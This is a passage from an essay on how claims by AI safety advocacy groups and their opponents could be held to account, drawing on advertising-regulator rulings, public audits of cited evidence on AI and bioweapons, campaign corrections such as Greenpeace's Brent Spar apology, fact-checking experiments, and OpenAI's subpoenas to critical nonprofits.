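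The press also simplified the ruling. *An Atrocity That Needs No Exaggeration* (Dealey, 2007), in the New York Times, reported that the coalition had breached standards of truthfulness. Smith and Reeves both objected, correctly, that the ASA had instead found breaches of its rules on divided opinion and matters of opinion. De Waal, who thought the inflated figure unwise, regretted that the headline had become "Save Darfur exaggerates". A panel can reduce this problem by starting each ruling with one sentence on what it found and one on what it did not.

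The coalition accepted the ruling but said it still believed about 400,000 people had died. These positions were consistent, because the ASA had only asked it to present the number differently. British newspapers had more freedom. Documents in Discover Leveson, an archive from the public inquiry into the British press, show that the press regulator rejected a complaint about Darfur death figures in three articles, one of which stated as fact that the war had claimed 300,000 lives.

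### Other rulings on campaigners

In December 2012, the first-aid charity St John Ambulance ran a television ad in which a man recovers from cancer and then chokes to death at a barbecue. On-screen text said first aid could help prevent "up to 140,000 deaths" a year, as many as cancer causes. The fact-checking charity Full Fact (2013) complained because St John Ambulance refused to publish how it had reached the figure. St John Ambulance lost, even though the ad had said "up to".

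The ASA first rejected the complaint, although it recognized that no proper research supported the number. Full Fact asked for a review, the Independent Reviewer intervened, and in December 2013 the ASA reversed its decision and banned the claim in that form. Adding "up to" would have helped the Darfur campaigners because published studies supported the top of their range, but it doesn't justify a number without such support. The reversal is also a good reason to give any new panel an appeals stage.

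In the summer of 2017 the ASA cleared two campaigns that many people found offensive (Osborne Clarke, 2017). One was a poster in Northern Ireland from the anti-abortion campaign Both Lives Matter, which said that 100,000 people were alive because of the region's abortion laws. The ASA found reasonable evidence for the figure in abortion statistics from England, Wales and Scotland, and said readers would understand such a round number as an estimate.

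That second reason is hard to reconcile with the Darfur ruling, since 400,000 is just as round. The evidence better explains why the results differed. The ASA thought the abortion figure was reasonably well supported, whereas the Darfur figure was at the top of a disputed range. If a panel accepted a round number as sufficient warning, advocates could use almost any guess as a headline figure.

The other ad, from Go Vegan World, called humane milk "a myth" and said calves were taken "fresh from their mothers' wombs". People in the dairy industry complained. The ASA decided that readers would take the phrase about wombs to mean very soon after birth, and found that farmers do separate calves from their mothers soon after birth. Government guidance recommended keeping them together for only 12 to 24 hours. The ASA accepted the emotional language because the claim was factually accurate. Osborne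 Clarke thinks the ASA also took into account that the public knows campaign groups have an agenda.

A ruling against Hacked Off, which campaigns for stricter regulation of the press, is closer to the problem with ControlAI's headline about nuclear war. Hacked Off's ad listed celebrities and writers who supported "The Leveson Royal Charter Declaration". Lord Justice Leveson had led the public inquiry into the press, but the charter was a response to the inquiry, not a direct outcome of it. The ASA told Hacked Off to make clear that Leveson had not "proposed, recommended, written or endorsed" it, according to the News Media Association's *ASA Rules Hacked Off Royal Charter Ad ‘Misleading’*. The association represents newspapers, so it had an interest in publicizing the ruling. By the same reasoning, ControlAI could not credit experts with a comparison they never made.

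The Fundraising Regulator, which began work in 2016, is a second watchdog for charity appeals in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Its code forbids charities from misleading people through inaccuracy, ambiguity, exaggeration or omission. The regulator normally expects people to complain to the charity first. It publishes its decisions but cannot impose fines. Its rules concern fundraising, so they might apply if an AI safety charity overstated its lobbying success in an appeal for donations, but not if it repeated the claim in a private briefing.

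### The same test on two claims about AI

The ASA's test can be applied to AI campaign claims from opposing sides. The test is to separate the factual parts of a claim from the opinions and identify what evidence each factual part needs. The ASA itself could not have ruled on the two claims below because neither was an advertisement.

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on November 18, 2026, calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), CAIS organized the statement and released it a day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. The signatories include psychologist Steven Pinker, computer scientist Judea Pearl, and leaders of the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, PauseAI and The Midas Project. If the groups judged complaints about one another under a shared code, it would be hard to find a judge for this statement who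 hadn't signed it.

The opposing claim concerns SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to assess them for catastrophic risks. In 2024 the startup investor Y Combinator wrote a letter against it that more than 140 technology companies signed, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The letter warned that the bill's penalty for perjury meant developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

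| Part of the claim | Fact or opinion | Evidence a panel would need |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape human control | Fact | Anthropic's own publications |
| It "races to build it first" | Mostly fact | Its share prospectus and research plans |
| It uses safety branding to court investors, employees and the public | Fact | The prospectus, job postings and marketing |
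| It "quietly weakened its safety pledges" | Fact | Its safety policy before and after the change, and how it announced the change |
| It lobbied for "self-serving regulation" | The lobbying is fact, "self-serving" is opinion | Lobbying records, letters and draft bills |
| It is "not a safe AI company" | Opinion | None for the verdict, but the supporting facts must be sound |
| People must reject its "reckless attempt to amass power" | Opinion, with a factual allegation about its aims | Internal documents or its leaders' statements, for the allegation |
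| SB 1047 included a penalty for perjury | Fact | The bill's text on the date of the letter |
| Developers could go to jail under it | Fact about the law | California's law on perjury |
| This could happen "simply for failing to anticipate misuse" | Fact about the law | What developers had to swear to, and what perjury requires |

#### The statement on Anthropic

CAIS could easily document that Anthropic issues warnings. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (September 2026) reported that technology leaders were warning that their own systems could endanger humanity. As for the race, CAIS says Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage. If the prospectus does present it that way, it would be good evidence that Anthropic is trying to build such AI, but CAIS would also need evidence that Anthropic wants to be first.

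The claim about weakened pledges is also easy to check. CAIS points to February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules. A panel could compare the two versions. CAIS could have more trouble defending the word "quietly", because news organizations covered the change and CAIS discussed it in its own newsletter. If Anthropic announced the change openly, CAIS should delete the word, but the more important part of the accusation would still be true.

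The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* mentions the argument, which Anthropic could use in reply, that a developer stopping alone would fall behind the others and do little to reduce the overall risk. CAIS answers that each loosened commitment speeds up AI development, which pushes other companies to loosen theirs. A panel should not choose between these arguments, because they concern whether Anthropic was right to weaken the pledge. A ruling on the facts would only need to establish that Anthropic weakened it.

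Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reports that Anthropic requested an amendment to SB 1047 under which the state's attorney general could sue only when critical harm was imminent or had already happened. Brookings judged that this significantly reduced the bill's power to protect people. This is some evidence for CAIS's charge that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills, at least for this one. Whether Anthropic did so for its own benefit is a matter of opinion, and the company could argue that the change improved the bill.

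"Not a safe AI company" is an opinion because people mean different things by "safe". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, also thinks Anthropic falls short, but for nearly the opposite reason. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she objects that Anthropic's safety policy concentrated on future catastrophes and neglected the harm chatbots do now. To rule on the claim, a panel would have to decide which critic's idea of safety was right.

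The same words are more open to complaint as a headline. The statement gives its reasons first, so a reader can see that the verdict is a conclusion. The press release's title, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), gives no reasons, and some readers might take it for the result of a test. The headline "Coalition says Anthropic is not a safe AI company" would make clear that this is the coalition's judgment.

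The introduction to the statement says that Anthropic "uniquely" portrays itself as an AI safety company. The word "uniquely" may be wrong, because Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, seems to portray itself the same way.

#### The claim about jail

The version of SB 1047 quoted in *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a letter from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), required developers to certify, under penalty of perjury, what serious harms a model might reasonably cause and how far their safeguards might fall short. A developer who lied in the certificate could therefore have gone to jail.

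But Y Combinator's letter said this could happen to a developer who failed to foresee a misuse. As Brookings explains, perjury in California means willfully stating something as true while knowing it is false, so a developer who honestly missed a danger would not have committed it. The bill's author, Wiener (2024), called the claim "categorically false" in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, and he was right on the law as written.

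Andreessen Horowitz conceded that perjury requires willfulness and knowledge of the facts, but replied that executives would have to make judgment calls about vague risks and could face criminal liability for leaving out some dire possibility. This is a reasonable worry about how prosecutors might behave, and Brookings mentions people who feared that an ambitious prosecutor would abuse the provision. Y Combinator could have raised this worry, but instead presented the danger as a consequence of the bill's wording.

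Other opponents made the point more accurately. *California's proposed AI safety law puts developers at risk* warned that committing perjury could lead to fines and jail time, which was true. a16z's *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha* said that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new state agency could send a developer to jail, which would have been accurate if it had said "knowingly misrepresenting".

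A fair panel would also hear complaints against the bill's supporters. Brookings examined only the opponents' misrepresentations. Wiener's letter said the bill applied to developers doing business in California, and Andreessen Horowitz answered that the text contained no such requirement, which anyone could check by reading the bill.

### Late rulings and limited reach

Complaints bodies are slow. The Advertising Standards Authority's *Non-broadcast Complaint Handling Procedures* sets a target of 115 working days, more than five months, for formal investigations of misleading ads. The Darfur ruling came about nine months after the ad campaign began. If someone had complained about the jail claim on July 1, 2024, when Wiener wrote to Y Combinator, a ruling that met the 115-day target would have come in December. By then legislators had replaced the perjury penalty with ordinary civil liability,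 and Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the bill. Brookings thinks such misrepresentations helped cause the bill's amendments.

Some cases need much less time. A panel could rule on the jail claim in a week, since it would need to read only one section of a bill and the definition of perjury. The ASA normally requires business rivals to write to the advertiser and allow five working days for a proper answer before they complain. If an AI company had to do the same before complaining about an advocacy group, the group could fix many errors within days, without involving the panel.

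By the time anyone complains, people have already seen the claim, and a ruling may never reach them. Solicitors Journal's *Regulator in the firing line* describes this criticism of the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) and others about its limited powers and scope. Campaigners had found that the ASA could not act on misleading environmental claims on pitch-side hoardings at a football match or in unpaid posts on an advertiser's own social media page. When the ASA then ran ads saying that it regulated ads "across all media", the campaigners complained that this was misleading too, but the ASA declined to investigate itself. A new panel would need someone else to hear complaints about its own statements.

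Similar limits would exclude much of what AI safety groups publish, including joint letters, unpaid posts and private briefings. A voluntary panel could set a wider scope, and it would also avoid the constitutional limits on how far US governments can punish false speech. Criticizing named companies is a large part of an AI watchdog's job, so the panel should not adopt the ASA rule that bars advertisers from discrediting or denigrating a named competitor when they compare themselves with it. That rule makes sense for competing consumer brands.

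### Complainants with an interest in the outcome

The complaint about Darfur came from ESPAC, an organization with a clear interest in embarrassing the campaigners. Its director, David Hoile, said it took money from one French and three British companies with interests in Sudan, but he would not name them. De Waal describes ESPAC's line as consistently pro-Khartoum. AI companies and political committees that oppose regulation would probably be among the most frequent complainants against AI safety groups.

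ESPAC was nevertheless right that experts disagreed about the figure. A panel that turned away hostile complainants would lose the people most likely to find mistakes. Rather than turn them away, the ASA publishes the names of competitors and campaign groups that complain, asks complainants to raise no more than three points about an ad, and may stop accepting complaints from people who send large numbers of trivial or vexatious ones. It also tries not to let organized letter-writing campaigns influence it. A panel for AI should probably go further and make complainants disclose their funding, since ESPAC disclosed only part of its own.

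These rules would not remove the burden on small groups. PauseAI's US branch would struggle to answer one serious complaint in seven working days, and a company's lawyers could easily write several. It would help to limit how many cases one complainant can have open against a group, and to give volunteers longer deadlines. Groups that keep their evidence on file when they publish would find it easier to reply, but replying would still take time.

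A rule that requires evidence can also reward those who hide it. The Save Darfur Coalition argued that nobody could verify the death toll because the Sudanese government kept investigators out. Reeves reported that a senior UN official had said there would be no more region-wide mortality studies because of harassment by Khartoum. In February 2004, a year into the worst of the violence, the official UN estimate was 3,000 deaths, which Reeves calls absurdly low in retrospect. He credits activists with forcing a closer look. A panel that treated official figures as true would have ruled against those activists even though they were closer to the real number.

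Sudan's obstruction does not show that the highest estimate is right, though. Campaigners could have given the range, named the sources, and said that Sudan was preventing a better count, which is itself an accusation. AI safety groups face a similar problem when they write about accidents with unreleased models, because the companies hold most of the records. A panel hearing a company's complaint about such a claim could ask the group for its evidence and the company for its records. If the company refused, the panel could say so in its ruling and decline to find against the group for lacking documents that only the company had.

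## The case for open criticism and voluntary correction

Open criticism can start immediately, while a complaints panel would need members, money and rules before it could hear a case. Anyone who can read a report can compare its claims with its sources and publish the result, and the group that wrote it can reply or correct itself in front of the same readers. Defenders of open criticism prefer it because no official decides what is true. A mistaken critic also does less harm than a mistaken panel, since other people can criticize the critic.

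Open criticism provides the four parts of accountability only loosely. Critics choose their own standard, readers decide who won the argument, and the only penalty is a worse reputation. Criticism can work only if somebody checks the claims and the group cares enough to answer. Both happened in a dispute over AI and biological weapons that began in 2023, and researchers have since collected much better evidence on the question.

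### The citations behind a warning about bioweapons

In September 2023 GovAI published *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a policy paper by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues. Anyone can download and modify an open model, including by removing its safeguards. The paper argued that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release this way, at least at first, partly because they might help people make biological weapons.

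A pseudonymous blogger, 1a3orn, who feared that such arguments would lead to a ban on open models, searched the paper for citations about biological risk and followed up every one the search found. 1a3orn looked for evidence on whether AI gave people anything they couldn't easily get from a search engine or a textbook, and whether a lack of knowledge was what stopped people from making these weapons. If the hard part is the laboratory work, an AI that explains the theory would help little.

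Some of the citations were to statements by AI companies. Anthropic had reported that biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours testing its models, and had concluded that a model without safeguards could help an attacker work faster than with the internet alone. 1a3orn considered this the best of the cited evidence, but Anthropic had not published the data behind it. Another citation was to an essay whose author called the risks "still largely speculative" and asked for careful experiments.

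The paper also cited an experiment in which Emily Soice and colleagues asked three groups of students without graduate training in science to use chatbots to find out how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four viruses and gave advice on obtaining them. This showed that chatbots would repeat dangerous information. But no group tried the same task with only a search engine, so the experiment did not show whether chatbots made the information easier to find.

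Others had cited it as though it settled that question. The Center for AI Safety used it in an overview of catastrophic AI risks, and two of the other documents that Seger and colleagues cited relied on it too. A reader who counted the footnotes would have thought there was much more evidence than there was.

While 1a3orn was writing, a related team released a second experiment, in which people with some training in biology questioned an open model stripped of its safeguards. The participants found several, but not all, of the steps for obtaining the 1918 influenza virus. This experiment had no search-only group either.

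One of the researchers on the second experiment replied in public, though nobody had the power to demand it. The researcher agreed that a search-only group would have made the work substantially more rigorous, and disclosed that the team had discussed including one and decided against it. The researcher also accepted that the experiment did not show that current open models significantly increased the risk from non-experts. A co-author of the GovAI paper, who could not be forced to reply either, wrote that 1a3orn had made valid criticisms of the literature the paper cited and of how strongly it had put its case.

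The researcher on the second experiment still held to the main argument, that future open models would be more capable, make fewer mistakes and give more people access to dangerous viruses. On this view, AI is useful as a cheap expert tutor that answers the practical questions a laboratory beginner would otherwise ask a senior student. The researcher asked skeptics whether they would also bet that AI would have roughly no effect on drug research over the next three to ten years. 1a3orn answered that most of a beginner's questions sound innocent, so a company's closed model would answer them too, and restricting open models would achieve little. A control group could not have settled this disagreement, which was now about policy.

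1a3orn also made mistakes, and other readers found them. They pointed to a footnote in which Seger and colleagues said they were not claiming that existing models were already too risky. 1a3orn admitted paying too little attention to the difference between current and future models, but complained that the paper also blurred it by discussing distant systems and then recommending action soon. 1a3orn had also suggested that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, might have got the science it wanted, since it funded many of the organizations in the chain of citations. Another reader replied that Open Philanthropy had also funded research that reached the opposite conclusion.

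### What later trials found

1a3orn had shown that the claim about bioweapons was unsupported in 2023, which left open whether it was true. Controlled studies soon tested it. In January 2024 the research organization RAND reported no statistically significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with AI and plans that teams wrote with the internet alone. The audit didn't prompt this study, which RAND had started before the audit appeared. OpenAI published a similar trial the same month, with 50 biology experts and 50 students, and also found no statistically significant benefit from AI. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven AI developers and lists a trial for only one of them, Anthropic, which had compared groups of eight to ten people with and without its model. The list leaves out OpenAI's earlier trial, but it is encouraging that an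 advocacy group was by then tracking which developers had run such trials.

By early 2025, AI models were outscoring most virologists on written troubleshooting questions, but it was unclear whether a beginner could use them to do laboratory work, as METR (2026) explains. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. One of the senior researchers was Luca Righetti, whose estimates of bioterrorism risk GovAI had sent to outside experts.

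Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading AI models, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

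Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference could have been due to chance. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a reduction) to 2.62 times. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

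So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. An opponent of regulation could therefore mislead people by quoting only the 5.2% and 6.6% success rates, as could a campaigner who quoted only the 21 steps, even though both would be using accurate figures.

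The effect was much larger on computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts working without it on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, although the AI models often scored higher on their own than when novices used them. The study had only 57 participants, and none of them did laboratory work. Together, the two studies suggest that by mid-2025 AI could give beginners a good deal of expert knowledge, but that beginners struggled to use it in the laboratory.

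Better evidence also brought people's views closer together, which no earlier exchange of posts had done. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters' estimates of biological risk fell within a notably narrower range after they saw the laboratory results and one another's predictions.

The models in both studies are now more than a year old, and developers describe newer ones very differently. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it could no longer confidently rule out that its best model would help people with basic science training develop such weapons. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that in December 2025 OpenAI described a model as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed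 still worried more about skilled attackers than about beginners.

In a controlled 2026 trial of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates earned 64% of the available marks with the model's help, compared with 37% with the internet alone, though none of their plans was fully workable. Anthropic later judged that a successor, Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

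In September 2026 Anthropic treated the next version, Mythos 5.1, as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known chemical or biological weapons. It called this a conservative choice because it was hard to be fully confident either way. It also concluded that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to invent a new weapon. Testers found that the model gave over-optimistic plans. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught its errors, while others carried them forward.

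Outsiders now criticize these assessments much as 1a3orn criticized the policy paper. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, pointed out that Anthropic based most of its conclusion about new weapons on the model's performance in exercises with human testers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that the November model had not crossed the line for new weapons either, but doubted that this kind of testing would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

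An advocacy group writing about this in December 2026 could accurately say that Anthropic treats its strongest models as able to help people with basic training make known biological weapons. It should add that the largest public laboratory trial tested much older models and found no clear effect on whether participants completed the work. A skeptic who cites the 2023 audit as proof that AI is harmless also goes beyond the evidence. The audit was a good account of what people knew in 2023, but it does not cover a model released three years later.

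### Greenpeace and the oil on the Brent Spar

Researchers expect criticism, and conceding a point can help their standing. Conceding is riskier for campaign groups, because their opponents will quote the concession. Greenpeace nevertheless admitted in 1995 that it had made a mistake in one of its most successful campaigns.

Shell wanted to sink the Brent Spar, a disused North Sea oil storage buoy, in the deep Atlantic, and the British government had agreed. Greenpeace activists occupied the buoy at the end of April. Drivers in Germany and other countries boycotted Shell's filling stations. In the last days of the campaign, Greenpeace said the buoy still held about 5,500 tons of oil. Shell had estimated around 50. On June 20, Shell abandoned the plan.

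On September 5 Peter Melchett, the head of Greenpeace UK, wrote to the chairman of Shell UK to apologize. The activists had taken their samples from a pipe leading into the storage tanks, not from the tanks. By then Shell had hired the Norwegian firm Det Norske Veritas to do an independent audit, which reported in October that the buoy held roughly 75 to 100 tons. Greenpeace's figure was more than 50 times too high, while Shell's had been too low by a far smaller margin.

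To its credit, Greenpeace apologized before the audit came out, but it knew that auditors were about to measure the oil. It might have been less forthcoming if nobody else had been able to check. The apology also came eleven weeks after Shell gave in, too late to help anyone deciding whether to join the boycott.

The mistake hurt Greenpeace's reputation. British television news editors were already complaining that summer that they had relied too heavily on its dramatic footage, and the apology gave critics an example they used for decades. The lasting damage is hard to judge, because people who disliked Greenpeace were the most likely to keep bringing up the mistake. Some wrote as if the whole campaign had rested on the 5,500-ton estimate. Greenpeace replied that it had opposed any dumping of industrial waste at sea on principle, and had published the estimate only a few days before Shell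 backed down.

Greenpeace kept its victory after admitting the error. Shell did not revive the plan, and in 1998 European governments agreed to ban the dumping of most disused oil installations in the northeast Atlantic. An AI safety group with a strong case for a ban or a licensing law could probably also survive admitting that one of its figures was wrong, though the admission would do more damage if the case depended on that figure.

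### GiveWell's list of mistakes

Greenpeace corrected one famous error, while GiveWell, a nonprofit that recommends charities to donors, regularly corrects itself on a public page of its own mistakes. A typical entry describes what GiveWell did, how it fell short, and what it has changed since.

The page describes an embarrassing episode from 2007, when GiveWell's founders promoted GiveWell on websites while hiding their connection to it. After users of one site exposed this, GiveWell's board demoted one of the founders, Holden Karnofsky. Anyone considering a donation can still read about the episode on GiveWell's website, though an organization that recommends charities for their honesty might have preferred people to forget it.

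GiveWell has also criticized other organizations' work. In 2011 it checked the calculations behind a widely cited estimate that treating children for intestinal worms cost $3.41 per year of healthy life gained. It found five errors, and correcting them raised the cost to about $326, nearly a hundred times as much. The estimate came from a large project backed by the World Bank and the World Health Organization, and had been in print for five years. GiveWell had no authority over either body, but it had a reason to check the estimate because it was advising donors on the same treatment, and it managed to get the spreadsheets.

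Eleven years later, GiveWell received similar criticism from the Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by their effect on well-being. The institute argued that GiveWell had not properly allowed for the benefits of deworming fading over time. GiveWell agreed that the criticism was useful and paid the institute $20,000 for it. It then ran a contest, with a top prize of $20,000, for anyone else who could find important flaws in its work.

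The mistakes page is limited because GiveWell decides what goes on it. A less scrupulous group could fill such a page with misspelled names and leave out the claim that mattered. It is also hard to know whether the page has made GiveWell more accurate or whether GiveWell keeps it because its staff already cared about accuracy. Still, such a page would take an AI safety group almost no effort to keep, and critics could easily point out an error that was acknowledged elsewhere but missing from the list.

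GiveWell also has an easier audience than most campaigners. Its donors choose it because they like careful analysis, so they may well think more of it for admitting an error. A legislator who has just repeated a group's claim in a speech will be less pleased to hear that it was wrong. News organizations face the same problem. *The Corrections Dilemma* (Freitag, Gochee and colleagues, 2023) found that when a news outlet corrected a story, readers' beliefs became more accurate but their trust in the outlet fell. A group that corrects itself may therefore lose trust that it would have kept by hiding the error, unless critics make hiding errors more damaging.

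### Whether fact-checking changes what people say

Criticism would do more good if the prospect of it deterred people from making false claims. The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler tested whether it does in the months before the November 2012 elections. Their sample was 1,169 American state legislators in nine states where the fact-checking organization PolitiFact had a local partner.

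Nyhan and Reifler sent about a third of the legislators, chosen at random, a series of letters warning that a bad rating from fact-checkers could damage their reputation and chances of reelection. Another third received letters saying only that researchers were studying the accuracy of politicians' statements. The rest received no letters. Nyhan and Reifler included the second group to separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of legislators knowing they were being watched.

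The researchers then searched for negative PolitiFact ratings and for news articles that questioned a legislator's accuracy. *The Effect of Fact-Checking on Elites* (2015) reports that they found at least one for about 1% of the legislators who had received the warning letters and for just under 3% of the others. The letters therefore seem to have cut the risk by more than half, at little cost.

However, only about 390 legislators received the warnings, so 1% of them is around four people, and a handful of extra news stories could have changed the result. The experiment also measured how often someone publicly caught a legislator in a dubious claim. Because journalists check only a small share of what state legislators say, this is at best a rough guide to how often legislators made such claims.

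Later results are mixed. Ma, Bergan and colleagues (2023) ran their own version of the experiment, looking at misinformation shared by state legislators, and found no clear deterrent effect. In Italy, Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio worked with a fact-checking company to publicly correct false statements by randomly chosen politicians. *Fact-Checking Politicians* (2022) reports that those politicians made fewer false statements over the following weeks. They also made fewer verifiable statements.

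The Italian result should worry anyone who wants better claims about AI. After critics catch a group using a wrong number, it might say only that superintelligence "could" arrive soon. It would then make fewer errors, but its audience would learn less. Critics can discourage this by objecting to vague claims as well as false ones, and by giving groups some credit for publishing specific numbers, even when those turn out to be wrong.

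The experiments also tested something more organized than ordinary open criticism. PolitiFact had paid staff, a familiar rating scale and an audience of voters, and legislators received letters saying it was watching them. AI safety groups have little reason to expect the same scrutiny. A blogger might spend weeks on one of their reports, or nobody might read the footnotes. A funder could make scrutiny more predictable by paying an established fact-checker to cover AI policy claims from both campaigners and companies.

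### Unpaid critics, small audiences and careless attacks

1a3orn's audit took many thousands of words to cover the citations on only one subject in one paper. 1a3orn suspected that the rest were no better, but wrote that checking them all was not possible without pay. Adding a citation takes a minute, but finding out that it doesn't support the sentence can take a day. The people who do this unpaid will mostly have a strong motive, such as fear of a ban on open models, and they will choose targets they already dislike. Prizes like GiveWell's are one answer, but they depend on a group's willingness to hear criticism of itself, and the groups that most need criticism are probably the least likely to offer them.

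Corrections also tend to miss the people who saw the original error. Guess, Nyhan and Reifler tracked Americans' web browsing around the 2016 election and found that fact-checks almost never reached the people who had read the false articles. The problem may be even worse for AI safety groups, which now pay for videos that millions of people watch. The argument over the missing control group took place on a forum where many AI safety researchers write, so a congressional aide who had read about the experiment in a policy paper would probably never have heard of the dispute.

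Silent edits make this worse. According to 1a3orn, the team behind the second experiment posted a revised version of its paper after the first complaints. The new version stated that training the model on virology papers had made essentially no difference to its answers, but included no test to support this. Its readers would not know that anything had been disputed. Greenpeace's letter and GiveWell's page are better models because both identify the original mistake.

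Some criticism is careless. In November 2025 a writer on the same forum published a post arguing that Anthropic was untrustworthy and listing promises it had allegedly broken. One commenter objected that readers could not tell which statements the writer had evidence for and which were inferences. The post claimed that Anthropic was as focused on commercial success as OpenAI. The commenter asked whether the writer knew how the two companies divided their staff, computing power or executives' time, or was relying only on the fact that both sell products.

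That was a useful question, but the commenter also speculated that the writer's nationality explained the suspicious tone. The writer protested, and much of the discussion turned to manners and motives. The commenter had disclosed that about two-thirds of their wealth was in OpenAI shares, which readers could take into account. But readers could not easily get a list of Anthropic's alleged broken promises, with a verdict on each, from the thread. A panel required to rule on the facts would at least have had to produce one.

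Critics can't force anyone to show evidence, either. When St John Ambulance refused to explain its figure for preventable deaths, Full Fact had to take the matter to the advertising regulator. In the bioweapons dispute, a biosecurity researcher said that people in the field had based their views partly on details too dangerous to publish. This may well be true, but someone with weak evidence would say the same. 1a3orn replied that an organization asking for new laws on the basis of secret information should hold itself to a higher standard than others, and should pay critics it trusts to examine the evidence.

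## Do accuracy rules silence legitimate dissent?

A panel or certifier with influence over AI safety groups might be able to silence people, at least indirectly, which a critic on a forum can't do. Opponents of such schemes expect companies and governments to use that influence against their own critics. These opponents want to protect legitimate dissent, meaning good-faith criticism or minority opinion that does not misstate facts, however alarming or unpopular it is.

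### The argument and the reply

Someone has to judge whether disputed claims are accurate, so organizations with a lot to lose from criticism will try to influence who judges and which claims are reviewed. They can also afford to file more complaints. A large AI company could file one about every report The Midas Project publishes, but the watchdog is too small to do the same to the company.

The critic also often has less evidence, because the company holds the records. Even a critic who wins has to spend time and money responding. Other groups notice, and drop claims that are true but would be expensive to defend. This is a chilling effect, in which people withhold lawful speech because they fear penalties, legal costs or investigation. If this is right, a rule against false claims will also remove some true ones, and critics will lose more of them than companies. The argument holds even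 if every judge is honest, so a promise to appoint honest judges doesn't answer it.

Supporters of accuracy rules reply that the argument about silencing dissent applies to courts and governments. A voluntary panel cannot seize emails, impose fines or jail anyone, and a group that joins can leave. If the rules cover only facts, the group can still demand a ban on superintelligence in whatever tone it likes. Abolishing the panel would not protect critics, since companies can already sue them.

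The reply is right about formal powers, but a voluntary scheme can become hard to refuse. Fact-checkers who wanted Meta's money needed a certificate, whatever they thought of the certifier. If a large philanthropy made its grants depend on a clean record with an AI panel, one bad ruling could cost a small group most of its budget. The risk to dissent therefore depends largely on how critics are pressured in practice, and how much of that pressure a voluntary scheme would reproduce.

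### OpenAI's subpoenas

On the evening of August 19, 2025, Tyler Johnston's roommate messaged to say that a man was at the door with legal papers. Johnston was the founder and only employee of The Midas Project. OpenAI had issued two 15-page subpoenas, one for Johnston and one for the organization, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025). A subpoena is a legal demand for evidence, and in US lawsuits either side can send one to people outside the case.

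Elon Musk had sued OpenAI to stop its conversion into a for-profit company. As OpenAI defended itself, at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it received subpoenas related to the lawsuit. Besides The Midas Project, they included Encode, the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation and the campaign group Ekō.

Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI #15*, on thezvi, reprints all nine of OpenAI's requests to Encode. Several asked about Musk's role in the group, including one for records of any donations from him. Others went much further, asking for the name of everyone who had ever funded Encode, with amounts and dates, and all its documents about how OpenAI was governed. OpenAI also wanted everything Encode had on SB 53, a California AI transparency bill that Encode was supporting and legislators were still debating. Johnston said the demand to The Midas Project amounted to asking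 for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee it had talked to about OpenAI's restructuring.

OpenAI said it wanted to know who was paying its critics. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary described the goal as transparency about whether the groups' backers owned stakes in competitors. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, pointed out that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side. He also said that lawyers normally start by asking for "all" documents, and that the two sides then narrow the request.

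A company whose rival is suing it has a fair reason to ask whether the rival is also paying for a campaign against it. But Michael Page, a former litigator, replied that Encode's brief already disclosed its funding, and that The Midas Project, Ekō and a third recipient had not filed briefs. Page had worked at OpenAI and had campaigned alongside several of the groups. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment work, also objected publicly, writing that the company should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one."

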